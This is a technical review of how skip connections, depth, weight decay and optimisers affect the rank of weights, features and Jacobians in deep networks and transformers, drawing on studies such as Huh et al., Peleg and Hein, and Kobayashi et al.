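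Low rank in the features is less harmful than low rank in the Jacobian. If each residual branch has only one weight matrix, ReLU adds a vector with a positive average to the signal at every block. These vectors share a direction, so they accumulate, and the features of all inputs converge on that direction. A second matrix prevents this by sending each block's average in a different random direction. However, with Pre-Norm, both kinds of network trained to accuracies within one percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10 at depths of up to 1,000 blocks, even though the features of the one-matrix networks started with an effective rank of about two.

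### Full rank at the start, low rank at the end

A network can have high rank before training and low rank afterwards, because the two ranks describe different weights and often different objects. The rank of the random network's Jacobian measures how many directions a gradient can travel along, while the data and the loss determine how many of them training uses. In Everett's example of a network with a ten-class output, the gradients of different inputs together had an effective rank of about ten before they passed through any block, because the output layer had only ten rows. The blocks then carried these gradients back without collapsing them.

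A trained network's function can have low rank even when the signals inside the network do not. A classifier with ten output scores has a Jacobian of rank at most ten, however many dimensions its skip connections carry. Training can also reduce the rank of the features, as in the neural collapse of deep residual networks with LayerNorm.

A temporary loss of rank does not always stop training either. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate of healthy 24-layer networks by 16 for 200 steps, with the skip connections intact. The rank of the token vectors fell below the threshold they used for collapse within ten steps, but the queries and keys still received gradients, and all eight networks regained their rank without intervention. Their loss, however, remained 0.86 to 1.04 above that of networks trained without the increase.

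None of this shows that skip connections cause a low-rank bias. Compared with a plain network of the same depth, they raise the rank before training, and they also weaken weight decay's preference for low-rank functions, because copying requires no weight. They make it possible to train the network, and other causes can then lead it to a low-rank solution. Everett suggests that a mild loss of rank might itself act as implicit regularisation, but does not test this.

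Small residual branches may both preserve rank before training and encourage simple solutions during it. They keep the Jacobian close to the identity, and small starting weights also produce the low-rank bias in products of matrices. Everett cites experiments in which transformers with smaller starting weights than usual learned to combine known rules, while those with larger starting weights memorised the training data. The researchers who ran the experiments suspected that small weights favour low-complexity solutions.

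## How much of the bias comes from architecture without gradient descent

Before training, a network with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. If this bias explains the low rank of trained networks, low rank should also appear without gradient descent. Researchers test this by measuring rank in random networks, training with optimisers that use no gradients, and drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data.

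### Low rank in random deep networks

Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random settings of the weights for plain networks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, each 32 units wide. They fed every network 256 random inputs and computed the effective rank of the table of cosine similarities between the resulting features. Deeper networks had lower effective ranks. This held for linear and ReLU networks, and for weights drawn from a normal or a uniform distribution.

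In a linear network, depth changes how often random weights produce each function, but not which functions the network can represent. Suppose every layer stretches the same four directions by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The effective rank is 3.60 for one layer, 2.94 for two and 2.07 for four, because multiplying the layers widens the relative differences between the stretches. The directions of random matrices don't line up like this, so the effect is weaker for them, but Huh and colleagues proved that the effective rank of a product of very large random matrices falls with every added factor.

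Based on these results, Huh and colleagues conjecture that low-rank features take up a larger share of the weight space in deeper networks, so almost any search would find them. The conjecture concerns the features before the last layer, and they make no claim about the simplicity of the whole function. They also think gradient descent's bias probably adds to this effect.

To test the conjecture, they fitted linear networks of 1 to 8 layers to a least-squares problem with six optimisers. Four of these use gradients. The other two were the evolutionary method CMA-ES and random search, which kept the best of 100,000 random draws. The final rank varied between optimisers, but deeper networks had lower rank with all of them. Random search is weak evidence, though, because it was the only method that did not reach zero training error, so its networks do not show which solutions depth favours.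 CMA-ES is stronger evidence because it fitted the data without gradients.

Depth also mattered when the starting rank was the same. Huh and colleagues started shallow networks from the low-rank distribution of a 32-layer network, and after training the shallow networks still had higher rank than the deep ones, although the deepest networks in this experiment did not fit the data perfectly. In a related test, deep ReLU networks without skip connections could not fit high-rank linear functions that shallow networks fitted easily. Huh and colleagues see this as a sign of the low-rank bias. They searched widely for better training settings and found none that removed the problem, but it is hard to tell a preference for low rank from a failure to train, especially since gradients also lose rank in deep plain networks.

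### Accuracy gains from extra linear layers

Huh and colleagues then replaced each layer of an image classifier with a product of several linear layers, which does not change the set of functions the classifier can represent. The table shows test accuracy for a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the effect of penalising rank directly.

| Change to the classifier | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
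|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Each layer becomes a product of 2 | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| Each layer becomes a product of 4 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Each layer becomes a product of 8 | 88.0 | 61.5 |
| Penalty on the nuclear norm | 87.0 | 58.1 |
| Penalty on the stable rank | 87.6 | 58.3 |
| Penalty on the effective rank | 86.9 | 57.2 |

The extra layers clearly improve accuracy, but not in every network. (The paper's text reports gains of 2.8 and 6.3 points for products of four, but its results tables list those gains for products of two combined with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.) On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, products of two raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 8-layer AlexNet, 0.9 for ResNet10 and 0.4 for ResNet18. They gave no benefit for ResNet34 or deeper ResNets.

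All the classifiers were trained with stochastic gradient descent, so these gains do not show that architecture alone is responsible. They are not clear evidence for a benefit from low rank either, because a penalty on the effective rank raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.2 points, compared with 4.2 for replacing weight matrices with products of two matrices. Huh and colleagues suggest that the extra layers combine the bias of the architecture with that of gradient descent, which a rank penalty cannot reproduce. Extra layers may also help for reasons unrelated to rank, such as faster training.

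### What happened with skip connections

In the same work, Huh and colleagues tested skip connections only in one short appendix experiment. They trained linear networks of up to about 30 layers on a low-rank least-squares problem, with and without skip connections, and measured the effective rank of the weights. Without skip connections, the rank kept falling as they added layers. With them, it levelled off after 8 layers, whether or not the network had batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, the residual networks became unstable beyond 16 layers.

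*Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) summarises Huh and colleagues' result as deeper residual networks showing no similar contraction of rank. That is fair, but the networks were linear, and their rank plateaued after 8 layers rather than staying constant at every depth. Huh and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The identity path may preserve directions that the weights would otherwise lose, or skip connections may effectively shorten the network by letting signals pass through only a few layers.

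The 2024 paper weakened the skip connections in a 12-layer network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The features improved, and the paper conjectures that this is because weaker skip connections encourage low rank. However, the relationship between skip-connection strength and effective rank became less precise as training went on.

### Simplicity that is not rank

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) found that skip connections and layer normalisation bias random networks towards simple functions, without any training. This looks like the opposite conclusion about skip connections, but the paper's measures of simplicity have nothing to do with rank.

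They sampled the weights uniformly from a range commonly used to initialise networks, and multiplied this range by a factor to test larger weights. Each network took two numbers as input and returned one. They evaluated it on a 64 × 64 grid, which turns the function into a greyscale image, and scored the image in three ways:

- **Frequency.** A Fourier transform splits the image into waves, and the score is the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave. A wave of frequency 1 and strength 3 plus a wave of frequency 5 and strength 1 score (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2.
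- **Polynomial order.** The same average, with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.
- **Compressibility.** The values, rounded to ten levels, go through a standard compression algorithm (Lempel–Ziv), and the score is the size of the dictionary it builds.

ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight size. With other activations, such as tanh and sine, complexity rose sharply with depth and with larger weights. Width made no difference. Skip connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation function tested, at any depth. Teney and colleagues' explanation is that stacked activations make deep functions complex, and skip connections provide a path around them. Layer normalisation just before each activation almost entirely removed the dependence of complexity on weight size.

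The three measures agreed closely, but none of them tracks rank. The identity map has full rank, but it is a polynomial of order one, which is about as simple as a function can be on the second measure. The function sin(100x) has one input and one output, so its rank is one, but its frequency is high. Rank could barely vary in these experiments, because the functions had one output, so their Jacobians had rank at most one.

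In random networks, extra layers make the features simpler by lowering their effective rank, but for most activations they make the function less simple by raising its frequency. Skip connections limit the loss of rank and lower the frequency. The claims that skip connections bias random networks toward simple functions and that they preserve rank are therefore consistent.

To test whether this preference survives training, Teney and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels. The trained ReLU networks represented more complex functions than they had at the start, but shuffling the trained weights within each layer brought the complexity back down. ReLU networks can therefore represent complex functions, but only with precisely arranged weights, which random sampling almost never produces. The researchers also built a network with no preference for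 any frequency. It fitted its training pixels perfectly but made essentially random predictions everywhere else, so fitting the data is not enough for good predictions without some preference from the architecture.

They also sampled sequences of 100 tokens from the language model GPT-2 with random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible, and changing the activation function or the scale inside layer normalisation altered their complexity much as it had in the small networks. They did not vary the skip connections in this experiment, so the effect of skip connections on transformers is inferred from the small networks.

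*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), a follow-up on activation functions, again concludes that the bias comes from particular design choices, especially the activation function. It uses plain networks to isolate the activation function's effect and notes that other parts of the architecture or the optimiser may already weaken the bias. The bias can also hurt generalisation, as when ReLU networks fail to generalise on high-frequency arithmetic tasks.

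### Random networks that fit the data

Random networks can have a bias that training then overrides, so a better test compares trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. The simplest method, Guess and Check, draws random weights repeatedly until the network makes no training errors. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way generalise about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that weights that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than weights that fit the data but generalise badly.

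*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. Guess and Check is only practical with very little data, because a random labelling of 16 images in two classes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a random labelling of 32 images has a chance of 1 in about 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein therefore used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most a few dozen training images in most runs. They tested LeNet (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network and a small ResNet, and trained without weight decay or data augmentation.

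In their main example, 2,000 LeNets of each kind learned to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 images:

| How the network found its weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used the starting weights in the second row. These are so large that the network's outputs are large too, so once it classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. Training stops there, with some images barely on the right side of the decision boundary. The scale of the weights does not affect Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without bias terms does not change its classifications.

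Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had already found. Training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%, although the networks already classified every training example correctly. Networks that generalise this well must therefore be a small fraction of those that fit the training data, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for this task. But the Guess and Check networks still did much better than the 50% expected by chance, so architecture and data together account for a good part of the accuracy.

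### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then found that wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, while the accuracy of Guess and Check and the probability that a random network fitted the data both stayed about the same. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD.

Guess and Check did consistently worse as networks got deeper, while SGD did worse or stayed the same, depending on the architecture and dataset. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Since depth harmed both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to architecture. They limit this conclusion to small training sets, because deeper networks generalise well with enough data and Guess and Check is far too slow to test on larger sets.

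Chiang and colleagues had found that width helps random networks too. They compared networks with similar loss, after dividing each network's output by the product of the Frobenius norms of its weight matrices. This product is an upper bound on how steeply the output can change, but the bound gets looser as the rank of the matrices grows. The 100 × 100 identity matrix, for instance, has a Frobenius norm of 10 but does not stretch its input. When Peleg and Hein normalised by an estimate of the actual steepness instead, the trend with width reversed. They base their conclusions on plain test accuracy, which requires no choice of normalisation.

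*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question in matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. It proves that as the factors get wider at a fixed depth, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one random matrix and ignoring the data. The proof covers linear networks and those with activations such as tanh.

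Each entry of the product is a sum of contributions from all the hidden units, so with many units the entries behave like independent normal random numbers. Knowing some combinations of them then reveals nothing about the others. In experiments by Alexander and colleagues, 15 measurements of a 5 × 5 matrix left 10 of its 25 degrees of freedom undetermined, and wide random networks filled these in at random. Gradient descent from small weights recovers the matrix in this setting, at least for linear products of two factors with suitable measurements. They describe this as the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation. The low-rank bias in such wide, shallow products comes from the path of gradient descent, since random weights that fit the data do not share it.

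Depth has the opposite effect in this theory. If the true matrix has rank one and the product is rescaled to a norm of one, the probability that Guess and Check generalises badly shrinks at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. This is because a deep product of random matrices is close to rank one, as Huh and colleagues measured, so almost any random product that fits the data is close to the true matrix. The result supports the parameter-volume conjecture in the simplest case. It also shows why depth can help random networks on one task and hurt them on another, since a bias toward rank one is only useful if the target has rank one. Peleg and Hein did not measure rank, so it is unclear whether a mismatch between this bias and the target explains their results on images.

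The networks in the theorems have no skip connections, and the rescaling acts on the whole product, not on each layer as in a transformer. The theorems also don't specify how large the width or depth must be before the effects appear.

### How much of the starting bias training keeps

Even if random networks have a strong bias, the training method affects how much of it remains. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from initial weights at 25 scales, the largest 25 times the smallest. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 did not close the gap.

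With the same learning rate, the gap was only 4.3 points for Adam and 4.0 for Muon. The effect of the starting scale could also fade under SGD. A learning rate ten times higher with a strong weight penalty left a gap of 0.3 points, and a standard, well-tuned recipe left none. Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of training time here. For SGD, they add up the squared learning rates of all steps and divide by the batch size, so the effect of the starting scale fades very slowly with small learning rates and large batches.

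The networks had batch normalisation, which makes most of the weights scale-invariant, so the starting scale probably affected the effective learning rate more than it affected the starting function. Weights 25 times as large change direction 625 times as slowly under SGD and 25 times as slowly under Adam. A network whose weights hardly change direction keeps features close to its random initial ones, as in the lazy regime. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation narrowed the gap for SGD but did not close it. Das and colleagues measured accuracy, not rank, but their results suggest that a rank preference of random networks would also persist under some training recipes and not others.

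### Architecture, optimiser or neither

The effects in untrained networks clearly come from architecture. Deep products of random matrices lose effective rank, and skip connections make randomly initialised networks compute lower-frequency functions. Peleg and Hein's experiments on images and Alexander and colleagues' experiments on matrices both indicate that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent. The optimiser can also change the rank of the solution, as when simplified Muon ended with a much higher rank than SGD on the same linear network. Weight decay is a separate source of bias, which Guess and Check leaves out.

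It is unclear how much of the low-rank bias in trained networks with skip connections and layer normalisation comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent. Huh and colleagues measured rank in residual networks, but only trained ones. Teney and colleagues removed training, but did not measure rank or require the networks to fit any data. Peleg and Hein sampled ResNets that fit the data and recorded their accuracy, but did not compare them to the same networks without skip connections. An experiment could combine these designs by using Guess and Check to sample small networks that fit the data, with and without each component. With 16 training images, this takes little enough compute to collect thousands of networks, and the effective rank of their features would show whether the architecture favours low rank on its own.

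## Rank measured in transformers during and after training

Researchers have measured rank in many trained transformers, from small image classifiers to language models with billions of weights. Some studied the change in the weights during training, and others studied the weights themselves, the features or the Jacobian. Nearly all the networks had skip connections and normalisation, so we cannot tell from the measurements alone whether those components caused the low rank.

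### Weight changes

Each attention head contains two products of two matrices, query times key and value times output. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved that gradient flow learns these products one rank at a time in a simplified transformer. All the attention matrices in their model are diagonal, they start very small, and training changes nothing else. The output then depends on the attention weights only through products uᵢvᵢ, one for each diagonal position of each product in each head, and

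duᵢ/dt = vᵢgᵢ, dvᵢ/dt = uᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss falls as uᵢvᵢ increases. From a starting size of α, the two weights need a time of about ln(1/α)/|gᵢ| to reach ordinary size. If α is 0.0001 and two positions have rates of 2 and 1, the first arrives after 4.6 units of time, when the second has only reached 0.01. The first then settles quickly. This changes the rates of all the others, and a new wait begins. Each stage adds at most one to the rank of one product in one head.

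The transformer in this proof has skip connections but no normalisation. The skip connections probably matter to the result because they carry the tokens to the output even when all attention weights are near zero. A head can therefore start learning before the heads in other layers do, and the time before learning starts grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, as in Rawal and DeWeese's case of two small layers.

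The theorem also requires smooth activations and a loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights, which excludes cross-entropy. Boix-Adserà and colleagues dropped all these assumptions in their experiments, training vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with Adam, cross-entropy and standard starting weights. The stable rank of the change in the query-key and value-output products rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the starting matrices. It rose more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In a six-layer vision transformer with layer normalisation, smaller starting weights gave changes of lower rank and made the stages easier to see, but the change was already of low rank at the standard scale.

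A single dominant direction can make the stable rank low, so the singular values themselves are better evidence. Boix-Adserà and colleagues plotted them for the vision transformers and found them concentrated in far fewer directions than those of the starting weights.

### Weights and features

Trained weights still include the random starting matrix, so a low-rank change during training does not make them low-rank. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yu and Wu, which found that trained transformer weights are not low-rank. According to that paper's title, the features are low-rank.

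This difference matters for model compression. A layer y = Wx can be compressed by replacing W with the nearest matrix of lower rank, but according to *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024), this usually causes large errors in pretrained language models because W has many sizeable singular values. Yu and Wu instead projected the outputs y onto the few directions in which they vary most on real data. The resulting matrix can be far from W and still give nearly the same outputs, since the errors fall in directions that real inputs rarely produce. The 2024 paper found high-rank weights and low-rank features in more recent language models too. A survey, *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025), also reports that the activations of transformers are closer to low rank than their weights.

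### Small batches and weight decay

Weight decay erases the starting matrix slowly, and what replaces it is a sum of recent updates. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turned this into a bound on the rank of the weights. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example is the product of a column vector and a row vector, which has rank one. A batch of B examples therefore gives an update of rank at most B. Over n steps with learning rate μ and decay rate λ, weight decay multiplies the old weights by (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ, while the updates made in those steps have a combined rank of at most Bn. Once the old weights have nearly faded, the weight matrix W lies within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

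B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

The argument requires only that the size of W eventually stops changing much from one step to the next. It holds for any data and any starting weights, whether or not training has converged. It also does not depend on what comes before or after W in the network, so it covers skip connections, and the same reasoning would cover layer normalisation.

The bound is generally loose, as Galanti and colleagues acknowledge. In their example of a network 10,000 units wide, with B = 6, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.008 and ε = 0.3, the formula gives a rank of about 7,100, which is below the width but not low. With a more usual batch of 128, a decay rate of 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, it gives 3.8 million. The bound is even looser for transformers, because the same matrix acts on every token and each token adds a rank-one term. A batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens could give an update of rank 16,384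 in a single step, if the matrix were large enough.

The formula correctly predicts which settings lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. The average count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, the batch size made little difference. They found the same trends in networks without skip connections (VGG-16 and fully connected networks) and in others with them, including a small vision transformer, so the effect can occur with or without skip connections. All these networks used some form of normalisation, so the experiments do not show what role it plays.

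### Weights that have stopped changing

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, a paper presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, studied the point at which training stops changing the weights. The pull of weight decay then exactly cancels the gradient:

λθ = −∇L(θ)

Every weight matrix is therefore a multiple of its own gradient, so the two have the same rank. In a deep linear network with a single output, that rank is one. For each example, the gradient of a matrix is a column vector times a row vector. The column vector is the same for all examples, so the sum of these gradients also has rank one. This result does not require small starting weights, unlike the results on products of matrices trained without a penalty.

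For nonlinear networks they prove a weaker statement about the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix. Averaged over the K layers of a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the ratio is at least

(λe)^(1−1/K) · e^(−1/K)

With three layers and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.30, so at least some of the matrices must have a few dominant directions. With λ = 0.0001, the bound is only 0.003, which even a matrix with 1,000 equal singular values satisfies, since its ratio is 0.032. The guarantee is therefore informative only when weight decay is strong.

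Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori point out that skip connections, layer normalisation and softmax attention all fall outside the assumptions. They nevertheless measured the weights of six pretrained transformers, including Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and found stable ranks far smaller than the matrix dimensions. They define stable rank as the Frobenius norm divided by the largest singular value, without the usual squaring. By this definition, a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of about 32 despite having full rank, and no matrix of that size can exceed 64. Small values are therefore weak evidence that training lowered the rank, and they do not contradict Yu and Wu.

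Once weight decay has removed the starting weights, the first layer responds only to directions that occur in the training inputs. To test a consequence of this, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also trained two small ReLU networks on tasks whose inputs had no directions in common, then added the two networks' weights together. The combined network did nearly as well on each task as the network trained on it, but much worse when weight decay was too weak.

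### Attention matrices as a nuclear-norm penalty

Weight decay favours low rank more strongly in attention layers, because they store their matrices as products. Among all ways to factor a given matrix as ABᵀ, the smallest penalty ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) equals the matrix's nuclear norm, and balanced factors, with AᵀA = BᵀB, reach it. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed that training with weight decay balances the factors for any differentiable loss.

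Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to ABᵀ. When training has stopped changing the weights,

GB = −λA and GᵀA = −λB

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ and the second by Bᵀ gives AᵀGB = −λAᵀA and BᵀGᵀA = −λBᵀB. The left-hand sides are transposes of each other, so AᵀA = BᵀB. Under gradient flow, the difference between AᵀA and BᵀB shrinks by a factor of e^(−2λt) whatever the data, so the two can become nearly equal before training finishes. From then on, weight decay on the factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product.

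Suppose a linear model's best unpenalised fit has singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the penalty strength λ is 0.5. In a two-factor model, the penalty subtracts λ from each value and sets those below λ to zero. This leaves 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the rank falls from 5 to 3. In a model that stores the matrix directly, the penalty divides every value by 1.5 and the rank stays at 5.

This argument for low rank holds whatever else the network contains, including skip connections and normalisation, as long as the loss depends on the two matrices only through their product. With QK-Norm, attention no longer depends on the query-key product alone, so the argument does not carry over to that product, but the value-output product is unaffected.

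Kobayashi and colleagues measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. They varied the weight decay of the attention layers and kept it fixed for the other layers. Stronger decay gave lower rank in a small transformer that had to recall pairs of tokens, in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and in a language model with 125 million parameters. A weight decay of 0.1, the value used for GPT-3 and Llama 2, noticeably lowered the rank compared with no decay.

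The effect on the language model's predictions was small. The table gives its test perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), with standard errors of at most 0.03.

| Decay rate of feedforward layers | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

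An attention decay of 0.1 was best in every row. Raising it to 0.25 hurt slightly, so too much pressure toward low rank in attention was harmful on this task, but changing the decay of the feedforward layers had a larger effect. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which lowering the rank of a trained language model's feedforward matrices improved reasoning, while lowering the rank of its attention matrices mostly made the model worse.

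A test for the same pressure in a large model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, found that matching rows of its query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, and that the penalty on the factors was nearly equal to the nuclear norm of their product. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that weight decay lowered the rank, because wide random matrices of equal scale nearly satisfy the same condition before training, and gradient flow without weight decay preserves it.

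### Jacobians of language models

A network with high-rank weight matrices can still pass on changes in its input along only a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts (*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2026) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They computed the Jacobian of every layer on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplied the Jacobians together. They calculated effective rank from the squared singular values.

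In Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, the last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436, and the product of all 32 layers had an effective rank of 6.7. In Gemma, the product of all 42 layers had an effective rank of 5.9. OLMo's developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training, including the random starting weights, so its rank can be compared before and after training. The product of all its layers had an effective rank of about 326 at step 0 and 42 after training. Both checkpoints have the same skip connections and normalisation, so these components do not produce the low rank after training by themselves, though they may influence how training produces it.

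Fernando and Guitchounts describe OLMo's effective rank after training as two orders of magnitude below its value at initialisation, but the fall from 326 to 42 is a factor of only about 8. OLMo's last layer alone has an effective rank of 4,006 at step 0, which is roughly two orders of magnitude above 42, but that comparison sets a single untrained layer against the whole trained network.

For Llama, and for OLMo's products of many layers, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values, so no effective rank there could exceed 512, whereas the figure of 4,006 comes from a full decomposition. Llama's 436 is therefore probably too low, and OLMo's 326 may be too, in which case training lowered the rank by more than a factor of 8. Each Jacobian also describes a single token processed alone, so it leaves out everything that attention brings in from other tokens.

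### The Schur test

Two matrices can have the same eigenvalues and very different singular values. The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099, so its effective rank is almost exactly 1. The entry of 10 above the diagonal makes the difference. The Schur decomposition separates the two parts for any square matrix:

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

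Here Q is a rotation (with complex entries), Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has non-zero entries only above the diagonal. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over the samples, scaled N, and recomputed the effective rank of the whole product. They also tried replacing N with a random matrix of equal size, and replacing Q with a different random rotation in each layer.

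| Change to every layer | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| N doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced by a random matrix | 215.9 | 349.4 | not reported |
| Q replaced by random rotations | 16.5 | 305.3 | not reported |

The first row should match the earlier measurements, but the value for OLMo is 55.5 here and 42 there, so the exact numbers are uncertain by about a third. Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models. In OLMo this almost restored the value at step 0, and doubling or removing N in the untrained network changed little. In Llama and Gemma the rank without N was still only about 40 to 45, so the eigenvalues and the rotations seem to account for a good part of the bottleneck there. The random rotations left most of the bottleneck in Llama but removed it in OLMo,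 which means that the bottleneck in OLMo depends on the directions used by different layers fitting together.

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the skip connections cause the bottleneck. They subtracted the identity from each Jacobian to get the Jacobian R of the residual branches, applied the same test to R, and added the identity back. The results were almost the same, so they conclude that the skip connections do not cause the bottleneck.

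The test cannot support this conclusion. Since QIQ* = I, subtracting the identity lowers every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves Q and N unchanged. Scaling N and then adding the identity back gives the same matrix as scaling N in J directly, so the two versions of the test are mathematically equivalent. The small differences between their results could come from rounding or from the order in which the decomposition lists the eigenvalues. Both versions keep the skip connection in place.

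### Falling rank and failed training runs

Low rank can also accompany training failure. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which a language model's gradients explode and its loss shoots up. In a 5-million-parameter model, the stable rank of the early layers' weights dropped sharply around step 20,000, before the gradients exploded. The Jacobians of neighbouring layers also became more aligned, meaning that the direction one layer amplified most was increasingly the one the next layer amplified most.

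Their explanation starts from the definition of stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value. A matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10 has a largest singular value of 2 if its stable rank is 25, and of 5 if its stable rank is 4. So if the Frobenius norm stays the same, a lower stable rank means that the matrix stretches some direction more. If every layer's Jacobian has a largest singular value of at least M and neighbouring layers have an alignment of at least a, the largest singular value of the Jacobian of L layers is at least (aM)^L/a. For 24 layers and a = 0.6, this lower bound is 0.13 at M = 1.5 and 132 at M = 2.

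For attention and feedforward layers, Ren and colleagues prove only that low stable rank raises an upper bound on the Jacobian, which makes large Jacobians possible but does not guarantee them. Proving the explosion would require a lower bound. They present the mechanism as sufficient to explain the failures they studied and do not claim that every failed run happens this way.

Ren and colleagues then developed an optimiser, MSign, that periodically sets all non-zero singular values of a weight matrix to the same value and rescales the matrix to its previous Frobenius norm. Muon does something similar to the updates rather than the weights. The team tested MSign on four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. All four failed with AdamW but trained stably with MSign applied every 100 steps. In the two smallest models, applying it only to the attention matrices prevented failure, but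 applying it only to the feedforward matrices did not. Intervals of up to 10,000 steps also worked, but 100,000 was too long.

This is better evidence of a causal role than the timing alone, because raising the stable rank prevented the failures. But it does not separate the effect of rank from the effect of size, because raising the stable rank with the Frobenius norm fixed also lowers the largest singular value, and that reduction may have prevented the failures.

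### What happens without the skip connections

These studies varied the starting weights, the batch size, the weight decay or the optimiser, or compared a network before and after training. None trained the same transformer with and without skip connections, or with and without normalisation, so they show low rank in several objects but not how much either component contributes to it.

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) removed skip connections, though from residual image classifiers rather than transformers. They measured the Jacobians of the residual branches, leaving out the identity. In a fully connected residual network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, about ten singular values of each Jacobian stood out from the rest. The leading singular vectors were aligned across blocks, so the blocks all amplified the same few directions. The number of these directions increased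 with the number of classes. The alignment was absent before training.

Li and Papyan then trained eight-block networks with and without skip connections. (With sixteen blocks, the network without them did not train.) The alignment between blocks appeared only with skip connections. This is probably because a skip connection keeps the same coordinates from one block to the next, whereas a plain network can rotate its features at every layer and undo the rotation later. Li and Papyan report this comparison only for alignment, so it does not show whether the Jacobians without skip connections also had about ten large singular values.

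Their theory does link the two. It replaces each branch with a freely trainable matrix Jᵢ and minimises the loss of a two-class network wᵀ(I + J_L)⋯(I + J₁)x plus a penalty on the squared entries of w and the Jᵢ. In one optimal solution, every Jᵢ has rank one, with the same direction and strength. Separating two classes requires amplifying only one direction, and sharing the gain equally among the blocks keeps the penalty low, much as in Boix-Adsera's linear networks. This model penalises the Jacobians Jᵢ, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the weights inside the branches.

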